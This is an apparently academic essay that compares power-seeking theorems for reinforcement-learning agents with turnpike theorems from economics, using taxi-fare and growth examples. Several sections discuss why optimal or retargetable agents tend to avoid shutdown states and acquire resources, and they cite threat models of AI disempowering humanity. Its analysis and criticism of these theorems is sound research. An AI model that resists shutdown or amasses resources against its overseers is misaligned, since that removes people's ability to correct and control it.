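A small change to the driver's fork shows how much the step-by-step condition matters. The island is still an hour away, and once there she can't leave. The bridge now leads to a hub, where she spends an hour and earns the hub's rate before going on to A or B for good. There are five states: the fork, the island, the hub, A and B.

For average reward, the hour at the hub doesn't affect the average. Theorem 6.13 applies, using a swap of the island and A. If the three final districts all have different pay rates, the best-paid one is across the bridge in 2/3 of the possible orderings of their rates.

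With a discount factor γ below 1, let I, H, A and B also stand for the rates in the four places. After the hour at the fork, which both roads share, the island is worth γI/(1 − γ). The bridge is worth γH + γ²M/(1 − γ), where M is the larger of A and B. Multiplying both by (1 − γ)/γ shows that the driver should cross the bridge when

(1 − γ)H + γM > I.

If the rates are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the left-hand side also lies between 0 and 1. The chance that a uniform draw I falls below a given number in that range is the number itself. The bridge is therefore optimal with a probability equal to the expected value of the left-hand side,

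(1 − γ) × 1/2 + γ × 2/3 = 1/2 + γ/6.

An impatient driver compares only the hub and the island, so she chooses each with probability 1/2. As she becomes more patient, the probability that she chooses the hub rises to 2/3.

Proposition 6.9 does not apply here, even though 1/2 + γ/6 is at least one half at every discount factor. Its condition fails because no swap can match the island option with a bridge option. The island option reaches its final state after one hour and stays there, while every bridge option spends an hour at the hub and then moves on.

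The conclusion can also fail. Suppose the five rates are 0, 8, 12, 14 and 15, which can be assigned to the five states in 120 ways. The table compares the share of these assignments for which the bridge is better with the probability that it is better when the rates are uniformly distributed.

| Discount factor | Bridge better, uniform rates | Bridge better, rates 0, 8, 12, 14, 15 |
|---|---|---|
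| 0.1 | 51.7% | 60 of 120 |
| 0.5 | 58.3% | 50 of 120 |
| 0.9 | 65.0% | 76 of 120 |
| 0.95 | 65.8% | 80 of 120 |

At a discount factor of 0.5, most members of this orbit favour the island. The bridge is then worth the average of the hub's rate and the better district's rate. The gaps between the five rates double from the top down (1, 2, 4, 8), so the average of any two rates is lower than every rate between them. The driver should therefore cross only if the hub and the better district both pay more than the island. Above a discount factor of 14/15, the hour at the hub is too short to affect the choice, and two-thirds of the orbit's members favour the bridge.

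If the driver could stay at the hub, Proposition 6.9 would apply, because staying at the hub would be a copy of staying on the island with the hub and the island swapped. The bridge would then be optimal with probability 1/2 + γ/4 for uniform rates. With the five rates in the table and a factor of 0.5, the count would be 60 to 60, the worst result for the bridge that the proposition allows.

For uniform rates, the hub without a loop has POWER 2/3 at every discount factor and the island has 1/2, so crossing the bridge always leads to more POWER. But POWER leaves out the reward of the state the agent has just reached, and the hub's reward can make crossing a mistake.

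### Agents that don't optimize

The pairing argument needs only one property of optimal policies, that swapping rewards changes the decision in the right direction. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, used this property to define a wider class of decision-makers.

Let f(X | θ) be the probability that a decision-maker brings about an outcome in the set X when its parameter is θ. The parameter can be a reward function or anything else whose parts can be permuted. The decision-maker is retargetable from X to Y if a single permutation turns every θ that makes X more likely than Y into one that makes Y more likely than X. This permutation sends different parameters that favour X to different parameters that favour Y, so in every orbit at least as many parameters favour Y as favour X.

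A stronger version of the theorem applies when n permutations each turn every parameter that favours X into one that favours Y, and all the resulting parameters are distinct, even those from different starting parameters. Each parameter that favours X then has n partners of its own, so parameters that favour Y outnumber those that favour X by at least n to one. At the original fork, each of the driver's two island-favouring orders has two partners, one from swapping the island with A and one from swapping it with B. The theorem therefore guarantees a ratio of at least two to one, which matches the actual ratio. The 2021 paper left open whether having many suitable permutations would guarantee a stronger tendency, and this theorem shows that it does.

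A decision-maker doesn't have to be clever to be retargetable. A Pac-Man player who picks at random among three endings, two of which involve surviving, qualifies trivially, as does one who chooses a number from 1 to 6 and dies only if it is 1. A player who always chooses death isn't retargetable, because changing the parameter never changes the player's choice.

Turner and Tadepalli apply the idea to the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player has five possible opening moves, one of which is to climb down a ladder. They show that a simple learning algorithm, which tries the moves and then picks the one with the highest estimated reward, favours the other four moves over climbing down by at least four to one across each orbit.

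Whether a player tends to survive can depend on what the rewards are assigned to. Suppose there are five opening moves and only climbing down keeps the player alive. If the rewards are assigned to moves, the learner usually chooses one of the other four and dies. If they are assigned to what is on the screen much later, an optimal player usually climbs down, because survival leads to many more screens. Both results come from counting permutations, and the mathematics doesn't determine which one describes a given machine.

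An algorithm's ability to learn also matters. DQN, a reinforcement learning algorithm from 2015, can't learn to leave the first room, so changing the rewards for items elsewhere has no effect on where it goes. An algorithm that can explore three more rooms might find a sword as well as the key in the first room. It may stay if it gets more reward for the key, but swapping the two rewards makes it leave to fetch the sword. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will generally be more retargetable, since people want methods that can teach a machine many different tasks.

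That is plausible, but being able to learn many tasks is weaker than Turner and Tadepalli's formal condition, which requires suitable permutations for every parameter in the relevant class. Proofs for even this one game take several pages. They also don't know how to apply the theorem to environments with infinitely many states that the agent only partially observes.

### Do the counts predict behaviour?

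Turning a count of an orbit's members into a prediction requires deciding how likely each member is. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* acknowledges in a footnote that counting all members equally is a choice, and that people may be more likely to specify some than others. The paper argues that without other information, one should expect an arbitrary reward function to favour power-seeking when the theorems' conditions hold. Designers do have other information, because they try to specify good rewards, but the paper suggests that it may still be hard to find members of the orbit that don't encourage bad power-seeking.

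This may be right, but it is a claim about how hard it is to design rewards, and the theorems are not evidence for it. Suppose the taxi company sets the rates and has a 90% chance of making the island the best-paid district. The driver then goes to the island with probability 0.9. The theorems still hold, because two other distributions in the same orbit, one giving the 90% chance to A and the other to B, outnumber the company's.

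Thorstad illustrates the point with a person who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two values gives a person who prefers robbery, but that doesn't mean the original person could easily have turned out that way. Adding blackmail and murder to the possible actions greatly increases the number of permutations that favour a crime, but hardly changes the chance that the original person commits one. Thorstad concludes that we can't infer much about how an agent will behave from facts about permuted values alone.

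I find no answer to that in the counting itself, and a good answer would have to come from evidence about training.

Upbringing usually steers people away from robbery. How reliably training steers an AI system away from harmful goals is an empirical question, and Thorstad is more optimistic about it than Turner and his co-authors are.

A second objection concerns what counts as a state. Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can move around in but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do outside, and entering it is optimal for most reward functions. For example, if there are eight dream states and two states outside, and the agent maximises average reward, the best state is a dream in 80% of the possible orderings of the states by reward.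 Either this is an easy way to make agents harmless, or sensible agents would treat all the dreams as much the same. In the second case, Thorstad argues, the number of states was never a good guide to behaviour, so the argument about shutdown loses its force too.

The second possibility is more realistic. An agent that wants to make tea gets nothing from any of the dreams, so for its purposes they are a single state. But it may be just as indifferent among most of the thousands of ways a game of Pac-Man can end. The theorems take the list of states as given and allow rewards to differ between any two states. They are informative about a real agent only if the listed states differ in ways that could plausibly matter to the agent.

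Thorstad argues that even if the counts did predict behaviour, they would not establish the case for catastrophe, because avoiding shutdown is different from seeking to disempower humanity, and an agent can want POWER in order to save whales. Proposition 6.9 also suggests that a robot will tend not to break a vase straight away, since that would permanently remove options. Turner and his co-authors present the step from their theorems to agents that accumulate resources at others' expense as a conjecture, and state that they haven't proved that superintelligent agents will seek power. Thorstad's objection therefore doesn't refute the theorems, but it does count against using them to prove the larger claim.

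Turner later criticized the setting more strongly. In a May 2023 note on his own informal account of the theorems, he called the account correct in its narrow technical claims but practically irrelevant to alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. He objected that it gives an unrealistic picture of what reward functions do. As Turner and Tadepalli explain, reward in reinforcement learning is a signal that changes a network during training. The trained network doesn't necessarily optimize for that reward, particularly in situations unlike those it trained on.

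Retargetability avoids part of this problem, because θ can be the reward used in training and f can describe whatever behaviour results. The theorem then applies only if permuting the training rewards would redirect the trained system's behaviour in the way the theorem requires. Turner and Tadepalli expect this to hold for advanced systems, but describe their reasons as speculation.

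## Is there a turnpike theorem for Markov decision processes?

Radner's theorem is about growing economies, so a comparison with power-seeking also needs a turnpike theorem for MDPs. Shapiro (1968) proved one in *Turnpike Planning Horizons for a Markovian Decision Model*. It states that in a finite MDP with a discount factor below 1, once the horizon is long enough, the best first decision is also optimal for an infinite horizon. This holds for any terminal reward that doesn't change with the horizon.

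The turnpike here is a decision rule, not a state or a mix of goods. In McKenzie's terms, it is an early turnpike. Kolokoltsov and Yang (2012), in *The turnpike theorems for Markov games*, distinguish turnpikes on strategies, like Shapiro's, from turnpikes on the distribution of states. The distinction matters because agents who follow the same rule may end up in different states if they start in different states, and the rule may make them cycle between states.

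### The proof

Piunovskiy (2021), in *Turnpikes and Random Walk*, gives a short proof. Let W_k(s) be the largest total discounted reward that an agent in state s can expect with k periods left. W_0 is then the terminal reward. With k + 1 periods left, the agent chooses the action with the largest value of

(reward now) + γ × (average of W_k over the possible next states),

and that largest value is W_(k+1)(s). Computing W_1, W_2 and so on in this way is a standard method for solving MDPs, known as value iteration. With an infinite horizon, the same equation holds with a single function W_∞ on both sides.

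Suppose two functions differ by at most c in every state. If we use them in turn as the value of the next state, the results for each action differ by at most γc, and so do the results for the best action. Each round of value iteration therefore shrinks the largest difference between W_k and W_∞ by a factor of at least γ. Writing ‖·‖ for the largest difference in any state,

‖W_k − W_∞‖ ≤ γ^k ‖W_0 − W_∞‖.

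Now take any state and any action that isn't optimal there for the infinite horizon. An agent who takes that action once and then acts optimally loses some amount compared with acting optimally throughout. Let Δ be the smallest such loss. It is positive because there are only finitely many states and actions. (If every action is optimal in every state, there is nothing to prove.)

Once W_k is within Δ/2 of W_∞ in every state, a finite horizon can make a suboptimal action look better by less than Δ/2 and an optimal one look worse by less than Δ/2. That isn't enough to reverse their order. The first decision is therefore optimal for the infinite horizon whenever at least K periods follow it, where

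γ^K ‖W_0 − W_∞‖ < Δ/2.

For example, if γ is 0.9, Δ is 0.1 and the initial distance ‖W_0 − W_∞‖ is 10, the condition is 10 × 0.9^K < 0.05, and K = 51 suffices. In a plan of 1,000 periods, at least the first 949 decisions must be optimal for the infinite horizon. This proof also shows that any exceptional periods must be among the last 51, whereas Radner's count does not show when they occur.

The turnpike integer is the smallest horizon such that, for that horizon and every longer one, the optimal first decision is also optimal for the infinite horizon. In this example it is at most 52, the first period plus the 51 that follow. Piunovskiy counts only the periods that follow, so his integer is one smaller. The definition must include every longer horizon because value iteration can find an optimal rule, then produce suboptimal ones, and only later produce optimal rules at every step, as Feinberg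 and He (2025) point out in *Properties of Turnpike Functions for Discounted Finite MDPs*.

### When several first decisions are optimal

Suppose the taxi driver is back at the original fork, where the island and district A both pay 30 an hour and district B pays 20. She can't leave a district once she has chosen it. If the company pays a bonus of 1 for ending the shift on the island, she should take the island road, however long the shift is. If the bonus is for ending at A instead, she should always cross the bridge. Both roads are optimal for the infinite horizon, so Shapiro's theorem holds, but her best first move still depends on the bonus. Piunovskiy notes that the theorem is useful when each state has only one optimal action.

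An action can even be optimal over an infinite horizon but not over any finite horizon. In the town from the first section, a driver in the suburb can work there for 20 an hour or spend an hour driving to the centre, where the pay is 30 an hour. At a discount factor of 2/3, both choices are worth 60 over an infinite horizon. But if the shift ends after T hours, with no bonus at the end, staying is worth 60 − 60 × (2/3)^T and leaving at once is worth 60 − 90 × (2/3)^T, so staying is better for every T.

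### How long is long enough?

The terminal reward affects the sufficient horizon K only logarithmically. With γ = 0.9 and Δ = 0.1, increasing the initial distance from 10 to 100 raises K from 51 to 73, and increasing it to 1,000 raises K to 94.

Suppose the driver is at the fork, the island pays 30 an hour, both districts across the bridge pay 20, and the company offers a bonus of 1,000 for leaving the cab at A. With a discount factor of 0.9, she should give up the bonus and go to the island if her shift lasts at least 24 hours. If the bonus is 10,000, the shift must last at least 45 hours. Without discounting, she gains 10 for each hour she works on the island, so the shift must last at least 102 hours for the smaller bonus and 1,002 for the larger one. Discounting lowers these thresholds because a longer shift delays the bonus and reduces its discounted value, while most of the discounted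 extra pay comes early.

The same K can therefore work for many agents who share a running reward but have different terminal rewards. These agents all have the same W_∞ and the same Δ. If every running reward is at most R in absolute value and every terminal reward is at most M in absolute value, the initial distance is at most M + R/(1 − γ). Changing the running reward can change Δ, the rule, or both.

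The bound from the proof can be much larger than the turnpike integer. For the driver in the suburb, with a discount factor of 0.9 and no bonus, W_∞ is 300 in the centre and 270 in each of the other districts. The smallest loss, Δ, is 7, which is what the driver loses by working in the suburb for an hour before leaving. The proof gives K = 43, but the turnpike integer is 4.

Most of the initial distance of 300 is irrelevant to decisions. Adding the same amount to the terminal reward in every state changes no decision, so we can choose the amount that brings W_0 closest to W_∞. This reduces the distance to 15 and K to 14. Decisions depend on the relative values of the districts, which settle much sooner than the total values. With four hours left, the best plan from the centre earns about 103 in total, about a third of W_∞. But the centre is already worth exactly 30 more than the suburb, the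 same as over an infinite horizon, because a driver in the suburb now leaves at once and falls one hour behind. More generally, *Discounting, Ergodicity and Convergence for Markov Decision Processes* relates the relative values to the speed at which finite-horizon policies converge, while the discount factor governs the convergence of the totals.

There is no bound that depends only on the discount factor and the numbers of states and actions. With γ = 0.9 and a centre that pays 30, a suburban rate of 27 makes the driver indifferent over an infinite horizon. If the suburb pays 26.9, she should leave only when at least 33 hours remain, and if it pays 26.99, only when at least 55 do. Raising the rate toward 27 makes this threshold arbitrarily large, even though the town still has three districts. *The Value Iteration Algorithm is Not Strongly Polynomial for Discounted Dynamic Programming* (Feinberg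 and Huang, 2013) uses a simple example to show that the number of rounds value iteration needs to find an optimal policy can grow arbitrarily quickly with the size of the problem.

### Discount factors to avoid

The turnpike integer is finite at every discount factor below 1, but it can be very different at two discount factors that are almost the same. With the original rates of 20 and 30 and no bonus, a driver in the suburb should leave at once if

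γ^T < 3γ − 2,

where T is the length of the shift. Above a discount factor of 2/3, this eventually becomes true as T grows. Below 2/3, it never does, and she should stay however long the shift is.

| Discount factor | Shortest shift for which the driver should leave |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 4 hours |
| 0.9 | 4 hours |
| 0.8 | 5 hours |
| 0.7 | 7 hours |
| 0.67 | 12 hours |
| 0.667 | 18 hours |
| 0.6667 | 23 hours |

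The number of hours grows without limit as the discount factor falls towards 2/3. When the discount factor is 2/3 or less, the turnpike integer is 1, because staying is optimal for every horizon.

Lewis and Paul (2019), in *Uniform Turnpike Theorems for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, show that in all but some exceptional MDPs, the turnpike integer goes to infinity near particular discount factors. They completely characterize this "taboo set" of discount factors and use it to warn planners who use rolling horizons. Such a planner finds the best plan for, say, the next twenty periods, carries out only the first decision, and then plans the next twenty from there. The method relies on twenty being at least the turnpike integer, and a small error in the estimated discount factor could make that false.

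The problem arises at discount factors where policies tie. *Differential Properties of Objective and Value Functions for Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2026) states that the range from 0 to 1 splits into finitely many intervals, and the set of optimal policies stays the same within each one. Feinberg and He call the discount factors that divide these intervals irregular. At some of them, the optimal policy changes, as it does at 2/3 in the taxi example. At others, another policy ties with the optimal one at that discount factor alone.

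Lewis and Paul proved that the turnpike integer has an upper bound on any closed interval without irregular points. Feinberg and He give a shorter proof and extend the result to some intervals that do contain irregular points. The turnpike integer can stay bounded around an irregular point, as it does in one of their examples, where the best policy changes at that discount factor. They also prove that for small enough discount factors the turnpike integer is at most the number of states, and that this bound can't be improved. Inside each interval, a small enough shift in the discount factor never raises the turnpike integer and may lower it, so they suggest trying such a shift when value iteration is slow.

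The warning is less serious than it sounds for most practical purposes. At a discount factor of 0.667, a driver who works in the suburb for an hour before leaving loses only 0.01. The horizon becomes long near a tie because the planner has to distinguish two decisions that are almost equally good. Feinberg and He note that value iteration doesn't have this difficulty in finding a policy within a fixed margin of the best.

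The growth of the turnpike integer near a discount factor of 1 matters more for a comparison with power-seeking, where several results concern very patient agents. Suppose two roads lead to two car parks where the driver earns nothing more. The first road has a fare of 10 in the first hour, and the second has the same fare in the second hour. The company pays a bonus of 1 for a cab left in the second car park. Over an infinite horizon the bonus never comes, so the first road is better by 10(1 − γ) at every discount factor below 1. That makes it the Blackwell-optimal choice. With a finite shift of at least two hours, it is better only if

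10(1 − γ) > γ^T.

This takes 230 hours at a discount factor of 0.99 and 4,603 hours at 0.999. Without discounting, the second road is better by 1 whenever the shift lasts at least two hours. An agent with an infinite horizon and a discount factor just below 1 may therefore choose differently from an undiscounted agent with a finite horizon, however long that horizon is. Both roads give the same long-run average reward.

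### What discounting does to the growth-theory proof

Shapiro's proof needs discounting because discounting makes the effect of the terminal reward fade as the horizon grows. In growth theory, however, discounting causes difficulties for the value-loss proof. Without discounting, if each period away from the turnpike loses at least d of value and an optimal plan can lose at most C in total, the plan can spend at most C/d periods away. With discounting, a loss of d that comes t periods from now counts as only γ^t d, and a loss of d in every period forever totals d/(1 − γ). If C is at least that large, the proof doesn't rule out an optimal plan that stays away forever.

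Suppose d is 1 and C is 20. Without discounting, a plan can spend at most 20 periods away from the turnpike. At a discount factor of 0.95, losing 1 every period forever adds up to exactly 20, so there is no limit on the time away. At 0.99 the same losses add up to 100, so a plan that starts away from the turnpike has to reach it after at most 22 periods. But a plan that stays on the turnpike for 200 periods and then leaves for good has a discounted loss of only 13.4, which is still below C.

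Restarting the value-loss calculation at a later date fixes this, because the rest of an optimal infinite plan is also optimal. If an allowance of 20 is large enough for any stocks the planner might have by then, no absence from the turnpike can last longer than 22 periods at a discount factor of 0.99. But the value-loss argument alone doesn't rule out the planner leaving and returning forever.

Economists therefore need further assumptions for discounted infinite plans. Kolokoltsov and Yang distinguish asymptotic from neighbourhood turnpike theorems. In an asymptotic theorem, the optimal path converges to the turnpike for every discount factor above some threshold. Many proofs of such theorems assume that utility is strictly concave, so the average of two different plans has a higher utility than the two plans have on average. In a neighbourhood theorem, the path eventually stays within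 a chosen margin of the turnpike, and a smaller margin requires a discount factor closer to 1.

Shapiro's theorem requires neither concavity nor a discount factor close to 1, because its conclusion is weaker. In the taxi example with a discount factor below 2/3, the turnpike rule is to work in the current location. Drivers who start in the suburb, the harbour and the centre all follow this rule, but their paths never meet.

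### Without discounting

At a discount factor of 1, a round of value iteration need not bring two functions closer together, and total rewards usually grow without limit. Piunovskiy instead studies W_(k+1)(s) − W_k(s), the value of an extra period to an agent in state s. If the span of this difference (its largest value across states minus its smallest) shrinks to zero as k grows, an extra period is eventually worth the same in every state. Piunovskiy proves that there is then a K such that, for any horizon T longer than K, the decision rules used in the first T − K periods must all be average-optimal.

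Suppose an agent forever follows the rule that is best with k + 1 periods left. Its expected reward in state s is W_(k+1)(s) − W_k(s), minus the expected change in W_k as it moves to the next state. These changes average out to zero in the long run, because W_k depends only on the state and can't keep rising. The rule's average reward is therefore a weighted average of the differences W_(k+1)(s) − W_k(s), so it lies between the smallest and the largest of them. A similar argument shows that the best possible average reward can't exceed the largest, so the rule falls short of the best average by no more than the span. Because there are finitely many rules, there is some d > 0 such that every rule that isn't average-optimal falls short by at least d in some state. Once the span is below d, the rule must be average-optimal.

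In the taxi town without a bonus, the third hour is worth 20 to a driver in the suburb and 30 to one in the centre. From the fourth hour on, an extra hour is worth 30 in every district, so the span is zero. By the theorem, the driver must then follow an average-optimal rule when four or more hours are left, which is exactly when the driver should leave the suburb.

The span does shrink to zero if, after some fixed number of periods, the agent has a positive chance of being in one particular state, wherever it starts and whatever it does. It also shrinks to zero if the best average reward is the same from every starting state and no average-optimal rule produces a regular cycle. Schweitzer and Federgruen's *The Asymptotic Behavior of Undiscounted Value Iteration in Markov Decision Problems* addresses a closely related question, giving necessary and sufficient conditions for the best total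 reward, minus the average reward times the number of periods, to approach a finite limit for every terminal reward.

### A cycle that never fades

The theorem can fail when there are cycles, as it did with seeds and seedlings in the growth model. Piunovskiy's counterexample is a walk towards zero from some whole number i, which ends when the walker drops below zero. The walker has two moves, which I illustrate with one set of numbers that fits the example. The steady move covers 2 units of distance and earns 2. The uneven move covers 2 or 3 units with equal probability and earns 2.2. The steady move earns 1 per unit of distance, and the uneven move averages only 2.2/2.5, or 0.88. One would expect a walker far from the end to choose the steady move, with any exceptions in the last few steps.

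The table shows the best total reward after each choice of first move.

| Position | Steady move first | Uneven move first |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 4.4 |
| 4 | 6.2 | 5.4 |
| 5 | 6.4 | 6.5 |
| 6 | 8.2 | 7.5 |
| 7 | 8.5 | 8.55 |
| 8 | 10.2 | 9.55 |
| 9 | 10.55 | 10.575 |

In the table, the steady move is better at every even position and the uneven move is better at every odd one. Piunovskiy proves that this pattern continues forever.

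Even positions are worth more for their distance than odd ones. An even position i is worth i + 2.2, while an odd one is worth less than i + 1.6. The steady move never takes a walker from an odd position to an even one, but the uneven move does so half the time. The uneven move earns 0.3 less than the steady move would over the same average distance, but it has a one-half probability of gaining slightly more than 0.6. Its expected gain is therefore always slightly more than the 0.3 it loses.

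To apply the undiscounted theorem, Piunovskiy treats each block of three positions as one period, so distance replaces the horizon. The span then approaches 1.2 instead of zero. Odd positions come first and third in one block and second in the next, so the optimal rule alternates between two patterns. Alternating is average-optimal, but using either pattern in every block is not.

The cycle depends on the steady move covering exactly 2 units. If the move also had a small chance of covering 3, and still earned 1 per unit of distance on average, another of Piunovskiy's results shows that it would be the only optimal move at every position far enough from the end. This would hold even if the chance were very small, but perhaps only at positions very far from the end.

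The counterexample rules out a turnpike theorem about the best decision in every state, but a theorem that counts periods, as Radner's does, would still hold. The advantage of the uneven move halves with every two units of distance, and at position 101 it is below 10^(−15). A walker who uses only the steady move loses less than 0.6 in total, however long the walk. From an odd position, the optimal walker needs at most two uneven moves on average to reach an even one, and then moves steadily until a last uneven move at zero. The expected number of uneven moves is therefore at most three, whatever the distance.

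## Do the two theorems vary the same part of the problem?

Shapiro's turnpike theorem compares agents who share a running reward but have different terminal rewards. The agents in the power-seeking theorems usually have no terminal reward, and differ in their running rewards. Both kinds of agent solve the same problem, which is to choose a policy that maximizes the expected value of

r(s_0, a_0) + γr(s_1, a_1) + … + γ^(T−1) r(s_(T−1), a_(T−1)) + γ^T g(s_T),

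where r is the running reward, g is the terminal reward, and s_t and a_t are the state and action in period t. If the horizon T is infinite, the last term drops out. Radner's planner, who gets nothing until the end, doesn't obviously fit this formula, but logarithms turn the growth problem into one of the same form.

### Growth as a running reward

Let p be the equilibrium prices and ρ(y_T) the planner's score for the final stocks. For any path of stocks y_0, y_1, …, y_T with a positive score,

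ln ρ(y_T) = ln(p·y_0) + [sum over t of ln(p·y_t / p·y_(t−1))] + ln(ρ(y_T) / p·y_T).

The intermediate values cancel, and the first term is the same for every plan. Each term in the sum is the logarithm of one period's growth in value, so it works as a running reward. The last term, the score per unit of value, works as a terminal reward. Because ρ is homogeneous, doubling all the final stocks leaves this term unchanged, so it depends only on their proportions.

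In the village, a period of farming earns at most ln 1.5, or about 0.405, and a period of trade earns 0, so villagers who want tools gain at most 0.405 in running reward if they farm in the last period instead of trading. But then only half the value of their final stocks is in tools, so their terminal reward falls from 0 to ln(1/2), or about −0.693. The loss is larger than the gain, so they should trade in the last period.

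A planner who wants only A, and ends with none, has a terminal reward of minus infinity, which no running reward can offset. In the three-good economy, where any good can become any other in one period, a penalty of 0.1 for ending with the wrong good leads to the same best plans as an infinite one. This is because keeping the stock in M for the last period earns only ln 1.10, or about 0.095, more than converting it to A. Planners with such different targets can therefore have terminal rewards that differ by only a small, bounded amount.

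### What changes with the goal

Suppose the taxi driver is at the fork, the island pays 30 an hour and district A pays 20. If the two rates are swapped, going to the island earns 10 less for every hour worked, which is 90 less in a ten-hour shift and 990 less in a hundred-hour shift. A bonus of 50 adds 50 to a plan however long the shift is. When choosing a long plan, the driver can therefore ignore a bounded difference in terminal rewards but not a difference in running rewards.

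However, the comparison depends on whether anything competes with the reward that varies, not on where that reward appears in the formula. If every road ends in a district that the driver can't leave, her average reward is that district's rate, which could equally be treated as a terminal reward. Turner and Tadepalli describe their average-optimal Pac-Man player in this way, as maximizing the utility of a terminal state. Tarsney also assigns random utilities to the final outcomes of a finite decision tree. In a forum post, *Seeking Power is Convergently Instrumental in a Broad Class of Environments*, Turner writes that the power-seeking theorems "were never about MDPs anyways", because they apply to any finite sets of lotteries over outcomes. Nothing competes with the varying reward in these models, whereas in a turnpike theorem the terminal reward competes with a running reward that adds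 up over the whole plan.

| | Turnpike theorem | Power-seeking theorem |
|---|---|---|
| What varies | The target, or terminal reward | Which state receives which reward |
| Which goals the claim covers | Every target in a class | At least half of each orbit, leaving out ties |
| What the exceptions are | A bounded number of periods | Some of the reward functions |
| What different goals share | A route | A direction at a fork |

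The logarithmic version also changes what a permutation means. In the power-seeking theorems, swapping the rewards of two states changes what the agent wants. If the rewards are growth rates, swapping them changes the economy's technology rather than the planner's preferences. For example, an economy in which A grows by 10 per cent and M by 5 has a different technology from one in which those rates are reversed.

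### Why neither theorem implies the other

The three-good economy has a turnpike, M, but its possible moves are symmetric, since from each good the planner can stay or move to either of the others. Suppose an agent moves around this network and receives a reward each period that depends only on the good it holds. If the three rewards are all different, the agent should go straight to the good with the highest reward and stay there, at any discount factor strictly between 0 and 1. Each good has the highest reward in two of the six permutations of the rewards, so staying at A, moving to B and moving to M are each the best first move from A in a third of the permutations.

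The result is the same if we swap the growth rates among the goods and keep the period without growth for each conversion. Whether A, B or M grows by 10 per cent, the planner should move to that good at once in any plan of five or more periods, so the turnpike is a different good in each of the three cases. Turner and colleagues proved in 2019 that all states have equal POWER in a network like this one, where relabelling can turn any state into any other.

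One power-seeking result does apply. By the corollary about shutdown, average-optimal agents tend not to settle in any given state. In this network, two-thirds of the permutations favour settling somewhere other than M. The same is true for A and for B, so the count gives no reason to single out the turnpike.

The fork is the opposite case. The driver should cross the bridge under four of the six possible rankings of the districts by pay, so there is a power-seeking tendency. Now suppose three drivers with the same rates must each hand over their cab in a different district. They can't leave a district after entering it, so each must go directly to the required one, and they are never in the same district, however long the shift is. The proof of the turnpike theorem fails here because a driver who goes to the best-paid district can't then move to a different required district.

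With a bonus instead of a strict requirement, the fork does have a turnpike for each order of pay in which one district pays the most, because the higher pay outweighs the bonus in a long enough shift. But the turnpike changes with the order. The two kinds of theorem have different conditions, and an environment can meet either without the other. A turnpike theorem requires one course to be better than the rest by enough to outweigh differences in the target, which usually means that agents must be able to join and leave it without losing much reward. A power-seeking theorem requires one set of options to contain a copy of another.

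### Putting the amount into the state

In the symmetric network, an agent with five units of A is in the same state as one with two, so growth doesn't affect the number of options. Growth can affect that number if the state includes the amount as well as the good.

Suppose a planner starts with one unit of A, must hold A again after 20 periods, and can freely discard any surplus. If the stock stays in A throughout, it grows to 1.05²⁰, or about 2.65 units. If the planner converts it to M in the first period and back to A in the last, the final amount is 1.10¹⁸, or about 5.56. By discarding some of this, the planner can also end with any smaller amount.

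Rounding final amounts down to hundredths of a unit gives 556 possible amounts, from 0 to 5.55. Without M, the planner can reach only the 266 amounts up to 2.65, so it can reach the other 290, or about 52 per cent, only through M.

Now suppose the planner's utility depends only on the final amount and has a single peak, which could be at any amount. In the orbit of such a utility function, each of the 556 amounts is the favourite equally often. For 52 per cent of the functions in the orbit, the planner must use M to reach the favourite amount. For the other 48 per cent, the planner can reach it with or without M, so no function requires avoiding M. This version of the problem has no running reward, because growth is now part of the transitions between states, so a permutation changes only which final amounts the planner prefers.

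The planner in growth theory, who wants as much A as possible, belongs to one of these orbits. Permuting that planner's utilities produces others who may, for example, like 2 units best, 5 units second best and 3 units least. Only one planner in the orbit ranks every larger amount above every smaller one, and Radner's theorem applies only to that planner. The power-seeking theorem applies to the whole orbit, but its conclusion is weaker. So if the state includes the amount, both theorems vary the same part of the problem, the utility of the final stocks, but over different ranges.

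The advantage of M depends on the length of the plan. With four periods, staying in A yields slightly more than going through M, so using M removes a few options and adds none. With five or more periods, using M adds options without removing any.

| Periods | Share of final amounts reachable only through M |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0% |
| 5 | 4% |
| 10 | 24% |
| 20 | 52% |
| 50 | 88% |
| 100 | 99% |

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states the general principle behind the longer plans. If an agent gains options and keeps all its old ones without any added penalty, the best value it can attain can't fall, whatever its goal. The paper adds that acquiring resources in practice can take time, change the environment or provoke a response. In the four-period plan, for example, the two conversions take up two of the four periods.

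The turnpike proof gives the shares in the table almost directly. A plan that spends τ periods off M can end with at most 1.10^T × (1.05/1.10)^τ units, and the most that any plan of five or more periods can end with is 1.10^(T−2). Dividing one by the other shows that the share of final amounts such a plan can reach is at most

1.21 × (1.05/1.10)^τ.

The horizon cancels out of the bound, as it did in Radner's proof. In a plan of 1,000 periods, a planner who spends 50 or more periods off M can reach at most 12 per cent of the possible favourite amounts. The bound therefore relates a number of periods to a share of goals. A short delay matters little, since keeping the stock in A for one extra period at the start puts only the top 1/22 of the amounts (about 5 per cent) out of reach.

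These percentages depend on treating equal steps in the final amount as equally likely. If equal percentage steps between 0.01 and 5.56 units are equally likely instead, only 12 per cent of possible favourites in the 20-period plan require M. If the lower limit stays at 0.01, the share never rises above 49 per cent, however long the plan. Under either method, no favourite requires the planner to avoid M, so the theorem's comparison still holds. But whether most planners need M, in the ordinary sense of "most", depends on how one weights the final amounts. Thorstad used Dreamland to make a similar objection about the number of states in a network.

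### A model in which agents take resources

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, also made resources part of the transitions and attached utility only to the final state. Their universe consists of separate regions, each with finitely many possible states. The agent has a set of resources, which can stand for energy, materials or technology. In each period it divides some of these among the regions and chooses an action in each. The resources allocated to a region determine which actions are available there. The action changes the region's state and may use up resources or produce new ones. After a finite number of periods the agent stops, and its utility is the sum of the utilities it assigns to the regions' final states.

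Extra resources can't reduce the agent's options, because the agent can always leave them unallocated. Free disposal plays the same role in growth theory.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove theorems about a region whose state doesn't matter to the agent. They call a plan for one region a "cheap lunch" if every action in it returns all the resources it uses and at least one action returns more. They first prove that if such a plan needs only resources that some optimal strategy leaves unused, there is an optimal strategy that takes new resources from the region. The agent might still not take them, since other optimal strategies may leave the region alone.

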